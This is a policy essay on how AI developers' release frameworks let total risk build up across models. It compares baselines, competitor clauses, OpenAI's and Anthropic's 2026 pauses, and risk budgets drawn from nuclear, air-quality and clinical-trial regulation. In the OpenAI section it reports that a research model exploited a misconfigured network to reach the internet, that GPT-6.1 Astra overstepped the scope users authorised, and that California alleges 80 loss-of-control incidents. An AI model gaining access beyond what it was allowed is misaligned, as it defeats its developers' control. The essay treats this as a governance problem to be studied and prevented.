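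If a company defines a capability threshold by what a model can do, it applies the same test to the twentieth model as to the first, however capable the nineteenth was. As long as the company does not redefine the threshold, this prevents one kind of drift, in which each release is judged only against the one before it.

A framework of this kind does not by itself limit the total risk. According to the Forum, developers judge whether "a particular deployment or training run" is acceptable. Each decision therefore covers a single step, and the risks that remain add up over a series of steps. The total is limited only if the company also limits the number of releases or lowers the risk it accepts from each one as releases accumulate.

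Since May 2026 OpenAI has had a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. The two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, so a running total of risk based on one definition might leave out harms that count under the other.

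### Compared with what?

Williams and colleagues point out that developers can measure marginal risk more easily than total risk. A test can show that people complete a dangerous task more often with a model than without it, even if nobody knows how often criminals will attempt the task. But the result depends on what resources the people without the model can use.

Suppose a novice has a 5 percent chance of completing such a task with 2023 technology, a 30 percent chance with the best AI models already available, and a 33 percent chance with a new model. The new model raises the chance by 28 percentage points compared with 2023 technology, but by only 3 points compared with the best available models. Both figures are correct, but a company that reports only the second makes the danger look much smaller.

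Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call these the pre-AI and post-AI baselines. They found that developers did not consistently say which baseline they used. The Forum's survey shows how much the comparisons varied in June 2025.

| Developer | What it compared its models with |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The world of 2023 when assessing a model before safeguards, but possibly rivals' safeguards when deciding what protection to require |
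| OpenAI | Rivals' models with similar abilities and weaker safeguards, under certain conditions |
| Google | Models already widely available, when setting security levels |
| Meta | Everything people could already do with existing tools, including other leading models |
| Microsoft | Available tools and information, including models with published weights |
| Amazon | Publicly available research and existing tools |

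If each release becomes the baseline for the next, small increases in risk compound. Suppose a rule allows every model to be up to 10 percent riskier than the one it is compared with. After n releases, the developer's newest model may carry 1.1^n times the starting risk, which is about double after seven releases and 6.7 times after twenty. If two companies take turns and each compares its model with the latest one on the market, the exponent grows twice as fast.

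| Baseline for the 10 percent rule | Permitted risk after 1 release by each company | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed reference model | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| The developer's own last model | 1.1 times | 2.6 times | 6.7 times |
| The latest model on the market (two companies) | 1.2 times | 6.7 times | 45 times |

If a developer uses its own last model as the baseline, a starting risk of 0.1 percent could grow to 0.67 percent by the twentieth release. No single step would add more than about 0.06 of a percentage point, an increase that no existing test could detect. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one severe harm across the twenty releases would be 6.1 percent, compared with 2.0 percent if the risk of each release had stayed at 0.1 percent. The Forum calls this danger "risk creep". Alaga and Chen also warn that each model may look incrementally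 safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable.

A stricter principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the best existing one. Applied to AI, this would stop the risk per model from increasing from one model to the next, but the total risk would still rise with every release.

A fixed baseline prevents small increases in risk from multiplying across releases, but the Forum explains why companies hesitate to commit to one. The world changes for reasons unrelated to AI, and a company that keeps to the standards of 2023 may fall behind rivals that do not. A fixed baseline also makes a new model look dangerous even when its abilities are already freely available and withholding it would make no difference.

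A developer could report a new model's risk compared with both today's models and 2023. The first comparison helps it decide whether withholding the model would reduce the danger, and the second shows how far the danger has risen. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the overall risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Preparation matters because a company may find that the total risk is too high even though withdrawing any one of its own releases would not be worthwhile.

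### Clauses about competitors

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks referred explicitly or implicitly to a model's risk relative to competitors' models. The six belonged to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. A company with such a clause might weaken its safeguards after a rival releases a similar model with less protection.

Anthropic's clause became broader. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024 it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025. Google DeepMind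 added one in February 2025 and removed the clause's most general sentence that September, but kept the option of lowering security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker protection.

The argument for these clauses is that a single company's safeguards may achieve little if a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model. The safeguards then burden the company and its honest customers without making anyone safer. If the company loses customers to a careless rival, the world may even end up less protected. Anthropic argued that in such a case the extra risk from lowering its own safeguards would be small.

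OpenAI's clause lets the company lower its safeguards only if it rigorously confirms that the rival's model has the dangerous capability and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that doing so would "not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and it must announce the change. It must still be more protective than the rival and share information to support its claim to be so.

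The requirement to stay more protective keeps companies from endlessly weakening their safeguards in response to one another. Suppose three companies each block 95 percent of dangerous requests, and a fourth releases an equally capable model that blocks 40 percent. If the first three follow OpenAI's rule, they may drop to about 41 percent, but none can go below the fourth. The least careful company therefore sets the minimum for the others, and that minimum falls again if a fifth company blocks only 10 percent.

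OpenAI's condition about overall risk could prevent the fall from 95 to 41 percent, but only if someone can check whether the condition is met. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company usually can. The company would have to measure a rival's capabilities from outside and assess safeguards that the rival may keep secret. Even with its own model, Opus 4, Anthropic could not settle what the model was capable of before release. Commercial pressure could also lead a company to overrate its own protections and underrate its rival's.

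### When would the total stay the same?

Even with perfect information, matching a weaker rival leaves the total risk unchanged only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues list three for deliberate misuse.

| Condition | Why it might fail | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers know about the rival's dangerous model | They may know only the more famous product | Questionable |
| Attackers can switch to it easily | A downloadable model may need expensive equipment and technical skill | Questionable |
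| Two unprotected models are no more useful than one | Attackers can combine the strengths of different models | Unlikely to hold |

Suppose 100 people would misuse an unprotected model, but only 30 of them know that a rival has released one. The rival's release makes a well-known company's safeguards pointless against those 30, but if the company lowers its safeguards to match, it could help the other 70 do harm.

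The number of accidents depends on how many people use a model. Williams and colleagues give the example of chatbots that worsen a user's mental illness. If an unprotected model seriously harms one user in a million, a rival's unprotected model with 10 million users harms 10 people. A company with 90 million users that drops the same protection harms 90 more, and the rival's model does not reduce that number.

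The case for matching a rival seems weakest for loss of control. If one badly protected model has a 1 percent chance of escaping its developer's control, adding a second with the same independent chance raises the probability that at least one escapes to 1.99 percent. Escaped models might also exchange code or strategies, which would further increase the combined danger.

Meta's framework of February 2025 has a related problem. A model meets Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and either model is enough for an attack. If each company expects the other to release, the attack would occur without its own model, so neither model meets the threshold. Both companies can then release, which results in a catastrophe that neither model was necessary for. The definition permits this outcome,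 although it is unclear how Meta applies it in practice, and a sensible committee would probably notice the problem.

Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two would have been enough to cause it. Each owner can say that the worker would have become ill even without working in their mine. Some courts would still hold every owner liable. Measuring total risk across the whole industry would also count both dangerous models, even though a marginal measure can leave both out.

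Repeated small exceptions can also raise the total risk considerably. Several companies might each lower their safeguards because the added risk seems too small to matter, and each would still be following its own policy. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic and note that it could go unnoticed without a regulator or another body monitoring the total.

The European Union's rules do not clearly exclude such comparisons. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice appears to let companies judge their security measures against model theft relative to models with published weights. It is less clear whether a company may judge its protections against misuse and accidents relative to a rival's.

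These clauses date from 2025, and developers revise their frameworks often. Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026. OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework during its pause in training that summer, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Companies need to revise their frameworks as they learn about new dangers, but a limit adopted for the first model may then no longer apply to the tenth. Someone checking a series of releases therefore needs to compare the policy versions as well as the models.

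### OpenAI's releases and pauses

OpenAI announced its first model with critical cyber capabilities about nine months after saying it was planning for "high" risks, and GPT-6 Cyber later received the same rating. The 2025 framework permits releasing a model with this rating if safeguards reduce the risk enough, so the question is whether the safeguards improved as fast as the models' abilities.

Suppose a model at the High level has a 1 percent chance of causing severe harm without safeguards, and its safeguards prevent 90 percent of such harm. The remaining risk is 0.1 percent. If the next model is ten times as dangerous without safeguards, its safeguards have to prevent 99 percent of the harm to keep the remaining risk at 0.1 percent. If they prevent only 95 percent, the remaining risk rises to 0.5 percent, even though the safeguards have improved. A move from High to Critical therefore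 shows that the developer needs stronger safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the remaining risk has gone up.

OpenAI did pause work or withhold a release several times, beginning with the training pause that summer. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a misconfigured part of the network and gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within the scope users had authorised, and later released GPT-6.2 Astra.

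The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better protected than the earlier GPT-6 Astra on at least one measure. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test of whether attackers could extract a model's hidden reasoning, which they could use to train a copy without safeguards. Attacks succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. The test did not address the problem that led OpenAI to hold GPT-6.1 Astra.

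OpenAI also changed what it wants to know before it continues training a model. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September 2026, it argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any leading reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long written safety cases in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

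Under a capability threshold, a developer adds safeguards if tests reveal a dangerous ability, so weak tests make it easier to proceed. A safety case seems better suited to deep uncertainty because the developer has to show that the model is safe enough, which is harder to do with weak tests. But a safety case covers one system in one context. Unless that context includes the models already released, a developer could make a sound case for each of twenty models and still leave out their combined risk.

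By November OpenAI had set out its precautions for each stage in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Researchers contain a model in restricted environments while they develop it. When employees start using it, it may have access to the wider internet, internal code and the company's messaging system, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on live monitoring. Public access requires protection against large-scale misuse. OpenAI said its safety cases call for stronger evidence about a model's behaviour throughout training, and that this would slow releases. It also built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

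These stages address a weakness of earlier policies that focused on public release. A check at release would have come too late to prevent the harm at Hugging Face. Stopping a research job within 35 seconds also limits how much damage a model can do during internal use.

Outsiders can now check some of this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organisations that study AI systems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as an employee. Apollo's six assessors will work inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but it may not ask them to remove a finding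 simply because it is unfavourable.

The company's record may also be worse than its own publications suggest. California has sued OpenAI, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". If these allegations are accurate, the near misses would provide much more evidence about the risk than the few incidents the public already knew about.

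### Anthropic's delay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 that companies should slow the improvement of AI so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he writes that developers can change the odds of disaster through how they train, test and protect their models, and that the right choices can make the risks very small. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster.

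This is a fair objection to calculations that give every release the same risk. If the first release carries a 1 percent risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total never exceeds 2 percent, however many releases follow. If each carries 10 percent less risk than the one before, the total stays below 10 percent. But if the risks stop falling, even "very small" ones add up without limit. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi also complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good practice can make the risk acceptable.

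Anthropic then postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a passage by Amodei quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend, and to protect its weights from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. News reports open with broader terms for what was delayed: "training" in the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), which later specifies pretraining, and "work" on the model in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

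The delay applied only to some models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that Anthropic released two updated models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. It adds that the company was withholding some newer models from general release until it had better tools for detecting misuse.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can confirm when pretraining starts. The company also decides when its security and alignment are good enough. In October, it had told prospective investors about a delay of more than a month. The blogger takes this as evidence that the delay is real, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, but also that the announcement wasn't new information. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have reached a point in its normal cycle when it would have been doing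 other training anyway.

Anthropic reports using the delay for work that could reduce the risk of its next model. According to Mathur, the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, was moving more than 100 others, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. ABC News reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

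Six weeks is still short compared with the time saved by faster development. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, progress that used to take 52 weeks takes 26. Even if all progress had stopped for six weeks, which it did not, the same progress would take 32 weeks, 20 fewer than before.

Anthropic also adopted a standing rule that, for 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model for research to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Tech Trenches points out that the company itself decides which research qualifies. Amodei wants a law requiring all leading developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

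A waiting period limits how quickly steps can follow one another. If developers had to wait 90 days before using each new model to help build the next, at most about four steps would fit into a year. With a 1 percent risk per step, the yearly risk would be 3.9 percent. A 14-day wait would allow about 26 steps and a yearly risk of 23 percent, though in practice training takes far longer than 14 days. But a waiting period caps only the number of steps, so it doesn't limit the total risk unless the risk of each step is also limited.

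### Limits that apply to everyone

In 2025, companies justified competitor clauses by saying that one company's caution achieves little by itself, and in 2026 this became an argument for common limits. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause when it called for shared standards. Amodei's proposed legislation would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved accordingly.

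In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a way to measure AI progress. According to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*, he wants to use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). Developers would agree not to go past certain levels, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

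Such a limit would remove the problem of comparing models with those of competitors, because it would be the same for every company. A careless rival could break the agreement, but its release would not automatically permit others to follow. Perplexity is only an indirect sign of danger, though, because two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in their safeguards or the tools they can use.

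OpenAI says the proposed limits could change as safeguards improve and human capabilities grow. This makes sense if the improvement is real, but someone would have to decide when monitoring is good enough to raise the limit, which is the same difficulty as deciding when safeguards are "sufficient". Even a fixed capability limit would leave companies free to release any number of models just below it.

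### Drift, correction or neither?

Between 2023 and 2025, more of the frameworks came to let a developer accept more risk when other developers did. Anthropic turned a narrow exception for emergencies into a broader permission to respond to rivals with weaker safeguards, and other large developers began to judge risk by comparison with what is already available. Some changes went the other way, as when Google DeepMind removed its general sentence. A permission to lower safeguards is also not proof that anyone used it.

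The decisions of 2026 look more like correction. OpenAI held back a model, interrupted training and extended its checks to earlier stages, while Anthropic postponed a training run to strengthen its protections. These steps slowed the companies down, and at least some addressed the weakness that had caused the problem. Most of OpenAI's changes came after something had gone wrong, so they are better evidence that the company reacts to failures than that it can stop before a serious one.

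Neither company's record shows whether the total risk is rising or falling. The move to critical capabilities increased the harm a safeguard failure could cause, while new monitoring and restricted access made some failures less likely. To compare the two effects, an outside assessor would need estimates of the remaining risk from successive models, measured against the same baseline, and a count of the models still in use. The decisions to hold and delay applied to individual models and training runs, and none set a limit on the total risk from the series.

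## How can total risk be limited when approvals are given one at a time?

Regulators in other fields also approve requests one at a time, and some keep a running total. A developer could borrow from how they handle changes to nuclear plants, new sources of air pollution and repeated tests of the same drug.

### Changes to a nuclear plant

The operator of a nuclear plant may want to test certain valves less often, or to keep running longer while a backup pump is under repair. Either change might slightly raise the chance of an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), or Regulatory Guide 1.174, explains how the agency judges such requests.

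The main measure is core damage frequency, the estimated number of core-damaging accidents per reactor per year. Engineers trace the combinations of failures that could lead to such an accident and add up their frequencies. The NRC looks at both the increase from the proposed change and the plant's total.

| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | How the NRC treats the request |
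|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the operator can reasonably show that the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers it without requiring a calculation of the total |

For accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can take shelter or leave, each limit is ten times lower. A change has to meet both sets of limits.

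A plant with a high total therefore has less room for new risk. An operator can ask for an increase of 5 in a million if the plant's total is 50 in a million, but not if it is 200 in a million. Very small changes could still add up. Suppose a plant starts at 50 in a million and each change adds 0.9 in a million. Every change is small enough not to require a calculation of the total, but the 56th takes the plant past 100 in a million (1 in 10,000).

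The guide deals with this through record-keeping. Ideally, the operator's risk model already includes the effects of all past changes. For each change not yet included, the operator submits the calculated increase in risk, the equipment affected, any compensating measures and the results of monitoring. If the total appears to be well above 1 in 10,000, the guide tells operators to focus on lowering it.

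Operators may also bundle several changes into one request. The NRC then expects them to assess each change separately and all of them together. They may not offset extra risk from a fairly common problem with an improvement that helps only in a rare event such as an earthquake. If operators later ask to alter part of an approved bundle, they have to check whether the bundle is still acceptable.

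The limits are approximate, and NRC staff have some discretion near the boundaries. Operators that approve their own changes don't, so if their figures exceed the limits, they can't treat the guidelines as met, though they can ask the NRC to review the case. An AI developer deciding on its own release is in the same position as these operators, so the stricter standard seems the right one to copy.

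### A shared allowance for air pollution

Where the air is cleaner than national standards require, American law limits how much of the difference a state can let factories use up, one permit at a time. The U.S. Code (*42 USC 7473*) requires each state's plan to keep sulfur oxides and particles from rising more than a set amount above a baseline. The federal rule *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality* gives the details, as they stood in July 2026 in the eCFR, the online edition of US regulations.

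The baseline is the concentration of a pollutant in an area, generally on the day the first large polluter submits a complete permit application after the programme begins. Later permits do not change it. The maximum allowed increase over the baseline, called an increment, depends on how strictly the law protects the area.

| Type of area | Fine particles (PM2.5) | Sulfur dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| Class I, including large national parks | 1 | 2 |
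| Class II, most other areas | 4 | 20 |
| Class III, areas with looser limits | 8 | 40 |

Suppose three plants in a Class II area would add 8, 7 and 6 micrograms of sulfur dioxide per cubic metre to the yearly average. The first two use 15 of the 20 micrograms available, so the third has to reduce its emissions or wait for someone else to reduce theirs. If regulators compared each plant only with the air on the day it applied, all three would pass, and so might a fourth and a fifth. The rule also forbids pollution above the national standard, even if some of the 20 micrograms is left.

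An applicant must count its own emissions together with other increases and reductions since the baseline. Increases at existing plants use up the increment even if they are too small to need a full review. Large new plants must also use the best pollution controls they can reasonably achieve, so an early applicant can't use up the increment with a design that pollutes more than it needs to. But the rule's impact test doesn't reserve any of the increment for later applicants, so one plant could take most of it.

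A state can move some areas into Class III, but it must first publish an analysis of the effects and then hold a public hearing. The governor and local governments representing a majority of the residents must also approve. If a company's permit depends on the change, the public should be able to see its application before the hearing. The largest national parks must stay in Class I.

### Repeated looks at a clinical trial

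Researchers testing a drug usually accept a 5 percent chance of a false positive, which means concluding that a useless drug works. The chance is higher if they check the results several times during the trial and stop as soon as one test is positive. *Sequential Analysis* gives figures that Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 for evenly spaced checks, with a 5 percent threshold at each. The chance of a false positive is 14.2 percent with five checks and 37.4 percent with 100.

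Five independent tests would give a 22.6 percent chance of at least one error. The chance is lower for a trial because each look includes the data from earlier looks, so the results tend to agree. This is another case where a shared cause lowers that chance.

The statistician Stuart Pocock proposed using the same stricter threshold at every look at the data. With three looks, a threshold of 2.21 percent keeps the total chance of a false positive at 5 percent. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson had already found that ten looks require a threshold of 1.07 percent. Those ten thresholds add up to 10.7 percent, and the total chance stays at 5 percent only because the tests overlap. Dividing 5 percent equally among ten looks would give 0.5 percent each, and *Sequential methods and trial protocols* describes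 standard corrections for multiple tests as too conservative for repeated looks.

These thresholds assume that researchers fix the number of looks in advance. A later method, alpha spending, instead fixes how much of the error budget they may use by each stage of the trial. Suppose the usable share grows in proportion to the data. Researchers who look after collecting 40 percent of the data may use 2 of the 5 percentage points. By 70 percent they may have used 3.5 in total, which leaves 1.5 for that look. If they add a look at 50 percent, it gets 0.5 and the look at 70 percent gets 1. The extra look doesn't increase the total, provided the results so far did not prompt it.

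Each amount is the chance that the first false positive occurs at that look, so the amounts add up exactly to the chance of at least one false positive. A developer could keep a running total of risk in the same way, by adding for each release the chance that it causes the first severe harm.

A look that finds nothing still uses up part of the error budget. A release that proves harmless should likewise still count against the developer's risk cap, because the developer has already taken that risk. Suppose a developer with a 5 percent cap instead stopped counting each release's risk once the release proved harmless. It could then make one release after another with a 2.5 percent risk, and over twenty releases the chance of at least one severe harm would be about 40 percent. A clean record may, however, lower the risk estimate for the next comparable release.

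### Signals agreed in advance

These three methods limit a total but give little guidance on how to change course when the situation changes. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, developed a method for this in water management, where nobody can put firm probabilities on the climate or the economy decades ahead. Planners choose the first actions now and work out which later actions could replace them. They also choose facts to monitor, called signposts, and set a value for each, called a trigger. They take the later actions only once a signpost reaches its trigger.

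A plan also has tipping points, where an action stops meeting its objectives. In one illustration, current policy begins to miss its targets after four years. Planners can then choose among four actions, one of which fails about five years later and forces a second change. A map of the possible routes, drawn like a metro map, shows these points before anyone commits to the first step. It can also show which actions would prevent planners from changing course later.

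Planners need only a rough estimate of when a tipping point will come, such as between 40 and 60 years, but the trigger has to come early enough for the replacement to be ready. For example, if a developer's monitoring might become inadequate in twelve months and a better system takes six months to build, work on the new system has to start within six months.

Haasnoot and colleagues illustrated the method with a plan for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands, and they acknowledge that no short-term result can prove that a planning method works. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, add that changing conditions can create opportunities. A release policy could include signals for both widening and restricting access.

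### A budget for releases

A developer could combine these methods into a risk budget for the whole series of releases. It would first fix a baseline, such as the state of the world just before its first model above a certain capability level. A late baseline would exclude the risk from earlier releases, as the air-quality rule excludes pollution that existed before its baseline date. The developer would record rivals' releases separately, to track changes in the overall risk without counting theirs as its own.

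The company would then cap the total added risk for a stated period and keep a running record of how much had been used. Each entry would give the estimated range of added risk, the reasons for that estimate, and the safeguards it depends on. If the company later weakened a safeguard, it would have to raise the risk estimate for every model that relied on it, much as a plant operator rechecks an approved bundle of changes.

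Before each approval, the committee would compare plans for the rest of the series. Suppose 2 percentage points of the budget are left and three models are in development. Model C would use 2 points and is worth +3 under every probability, while D and E would use 1 point each and are worth +2 each. If C is ready first and the committee considers it alone, C uses up the budget. Comparing plans shows that D and E together are better by 1. The committee would then have to keep the budget free for them, which takes the same resolve as following any other plan.

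The company would also write down its stopping conditions before each release, because if it chose them after an incident, it could choose ones that the incident did not meet. For example, it might suspend access if customers get around a safeguard twice in 90 days, or if its models gain unauthorised internet access again. Someone who doesn't answer to the sales team should be able to order the suspension.

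The company could limit how much of the risk budget it uses in any calendar year, for instance to 1 percentage point. This would keep it from using the whole budget before it has learned anything from the early releases, and would give slow harms time to appear.

### Which figure to charge

Suppose the cap is 5 percent and earlier releases have used 3 percent, counting each at its highest estimate. The developer now proposes a release whose added risk is between 0.5 and 2.5 percent.

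| Figure charged | Total after the release | Decision under the 5 percent cap |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest, 0.5% | 3.5% | Approve, with 1.5 points left |
| Midpoint, 1.5% | 4.5% | Approve, with 0.5 points left |
| Highest, 2.5% | 5.5% | Refuse |

Nobody disputes the evidence in this table, but the decision depends entirely on which end of the range the developer counts toward the total. Correcting for the chance that an earlier release has already caused harm lowers the highest total slightly, to 5.4 percent, which is still too high.

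If the developer counts the lowest figure against the cap, it can make four such releases before it reaches the cap, but the total could then be as high as 13 percent. This also favors developers that test less, because their range is wider and only its low end counts. Counting the highest figure gives the developer a reason to test. If further tests lowered that figure from 2.5 to 1.9 percent, the total would be 4.9 percent and the release could go ahead.

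The NRC compares average estimates with its limits and then checks whether other reasonable assumptions would change the result. The developer's evidence doesn't support a single average, but if the developer used the midpoint anyway, checking other assumptions would still show that the total might be 5.5 percent. At a nuclear plant, such a result could lead to extra safeguards or closer monitoring instead of a refusal.

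For a severe harm, counting each release at its highest risk estimate seems the better default, but adding those estimates can overstate the total risk. Suppose the earlier releases carry a 3 percent risk if attackers mainly lack skill and a 1 percent risk if they mainly lack previously unknown flaws to exploit. For the new release, the risks in those two cases are 0.5 and 2.5 percent. Adding the highest estimates gives 5.5 percent, which could be the true total if both risks were highest in the same case. Here the total is 3.5 percent in either case, so the release is within the cap. The developer can see this only if it records what each estimate depends on.

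Counting the highest figure against the cap can also rule out the first release when evidence is thin, but starting with a small release can help. Suppose giving the model to 50 vetted customers would add at most 0.8 points, bringing the total to 3.8 percent. If the developer then learns that general access would add at most another 0.9 points, the total would be 4.7 percent, which is within the cap. A pace limit of 1 point a year would still delay general access until the following year, because the two stages together add 1.7 points. The NRC similarly expects a slower, phased introduction when the uncertainty about a change is high. Publishing the weights can't be staged this way, so the developer would have to count its full risk at once.

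### Can anyone measure the total?

A 5 percent cap on total risk is of little use if nobody can tell whether the risk is 2 percent or 20 percent. Nuclear engineers have records of how often pumps and valves fail. There is no comparable record for catastrophic misuse of AI, and attackers, unlike equipment, change their methods to get around safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues note that frontier AI lacks a stable scientific consensus because the technology changes so fast, and that most existing standards for managing AI risk were written for narrower systems.

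The nuclear industry has solved only part of this problem. Its first systematic risk estimates, published in 1975, drew heavy criticism, and the methods took decades to improve. The NRC still acknowledges that risk models can't explicitly include how well an organisation performs, and that it is difficult, if not impossible, to determine the size of a risk the analysis leaves out. It therefore requires several layers of protection, so that the public does not depend on one safeguard or on a correct calculation. An AI risk budget would need the same support from containment, monitoring and plans for responding to an attack.

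Core damage frequency is itself a substitute for the risk of deaths from radiation. The NRC ultimately wants to limit those deaths, but estimating them would require a longer and more uncertain calculation. A developer could also use a substitute, such as the number of people with unmonitored access to a model above a capability threshold. That number would be easier to measure than the risk of catastrophe, but engineers know much more about how core damage leads to deaths than anyone knows about how access to a model leads to catastrophe.

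Even rough estimates would reveal some inconsistencies. If a company recorded a risk of 0.5 percent for one model and 0.3 percent for a more capable successor with the same safeguards, it would have to explain why the second figure was lower. Checking for such inconsistencies is a more modest use of the risk account than guaranteeing a total below 5 percent, and probably all it could support at first.

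### Gaming the count

A total budget removes much of the advantage of splitting a release, unless parts below a certain size do not count towards it. For air pollution, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2007) proposed thresholds below which a contribution would count as insignificant, and its *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) for Particulate Matter Less Than 2.5 Micrometers* (2010) adopted them as a screening tool. If regulators approved every contribution below such a threshold even where the pollution allowance was used up, enough small plants could together exceed the allowance by any amount. The current rule's impact test contains no such threshold.

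The current rule still gives companies a reason to split projects. At a large existing plant, a project that adds 39 tons of sulfur dioxide a year avoids the full review, which starts at 40. But under the regulations in the eCFR, emissions increases at any plant after the baseline date count against the increment, so splitting a project doesn't increase the total pollution allowed.

Alpha spending handles the counting problem well because researchers can add an interim look at the data without enlarging the error budget. The air-quality rule handles most of the problem because regulators can measure or model emissions. In AI, a developer could describe a new model as a minor update or keep its most dangerous work inside the company. A risk budget for AI would therefore have to cover training, internal use and updates as well as public releases. It would also need estimates from someone other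 than the developer, because underestimating a risk would let the developer take more total risk than the budget allows, as splitting a release does when each part is judged separately.

A company could also reset the account too often or raise the cap. Even with a yearly limit, risk can build up over a decade. Based on the public process for loosening an area's pollution limits, a company could be allowed to raise its cap only after publishing its reasons, naming the models that need the extra room, and getting approval from an outside body.

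### Other developers

One developer's budget does not limit what its rivals do, and most methods from other fields don't solve this problem either. The NRC's guide sets limits for each reactor. If 100 reactors each had a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of at least one core-damaging accident over 40 years would be about 33 percent. Similarly, each clinical trial has its own error budget, however many other trials are under way.

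Only the air-quality rule makes separate companies share one allowance. It works because a company needs a permit before it can build a large plant, and the government can refuse any new applicant. Most of the pollution also affects only a known area. Published model weights can reach any country, so a shared budget for AI would need authorities with similar powers wherever leading developers work.

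They would also have to decide how to divide the budget. If five companies shared a 5 percent cap equally, each would have 1 percent and a sixth company would have nothing. If the first to apply could take as much of the budget as it wanted, a company that expected the budget to run out would have a reason to release early. A developer can adopt its own budget without such an agreement, but that limits only its own contribution to the total risk.

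### Benefits

A cap also ignores benefits. It could block a model that would save many lives because the model adds 2.1 percentage points of risk when only 2 remain, yet allow a trivial product that adds half a point.

Other fields keep the limit and add separate tests of benefit. The NRC says the benefits of a change should be in proportion to any added risk, even if the risk is within the limits. A developer could apply the same test, so that a trivial product wouldn't get part of the risk budget just because there was room. Comparing whole release plans would also help the developer save room for more valuable models.

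The NRC is more lenient with changes that clearly reduce risk and does not require an assessment of the plant's total risk for them. A budget for added risk could treat AI releases the same way, which would avoid situations where a cap on total risk forbids both releasing a model and holding it back. The developer would need good evidence that a release lowers risk. A useful guide is the air-quality rule, which lets a company count a reduction at its plant against an increase there only if the reduction is enforceable and about as important for public health as the increase. A similar rule for AI would not let a developer count a promise to improve monitoring later.

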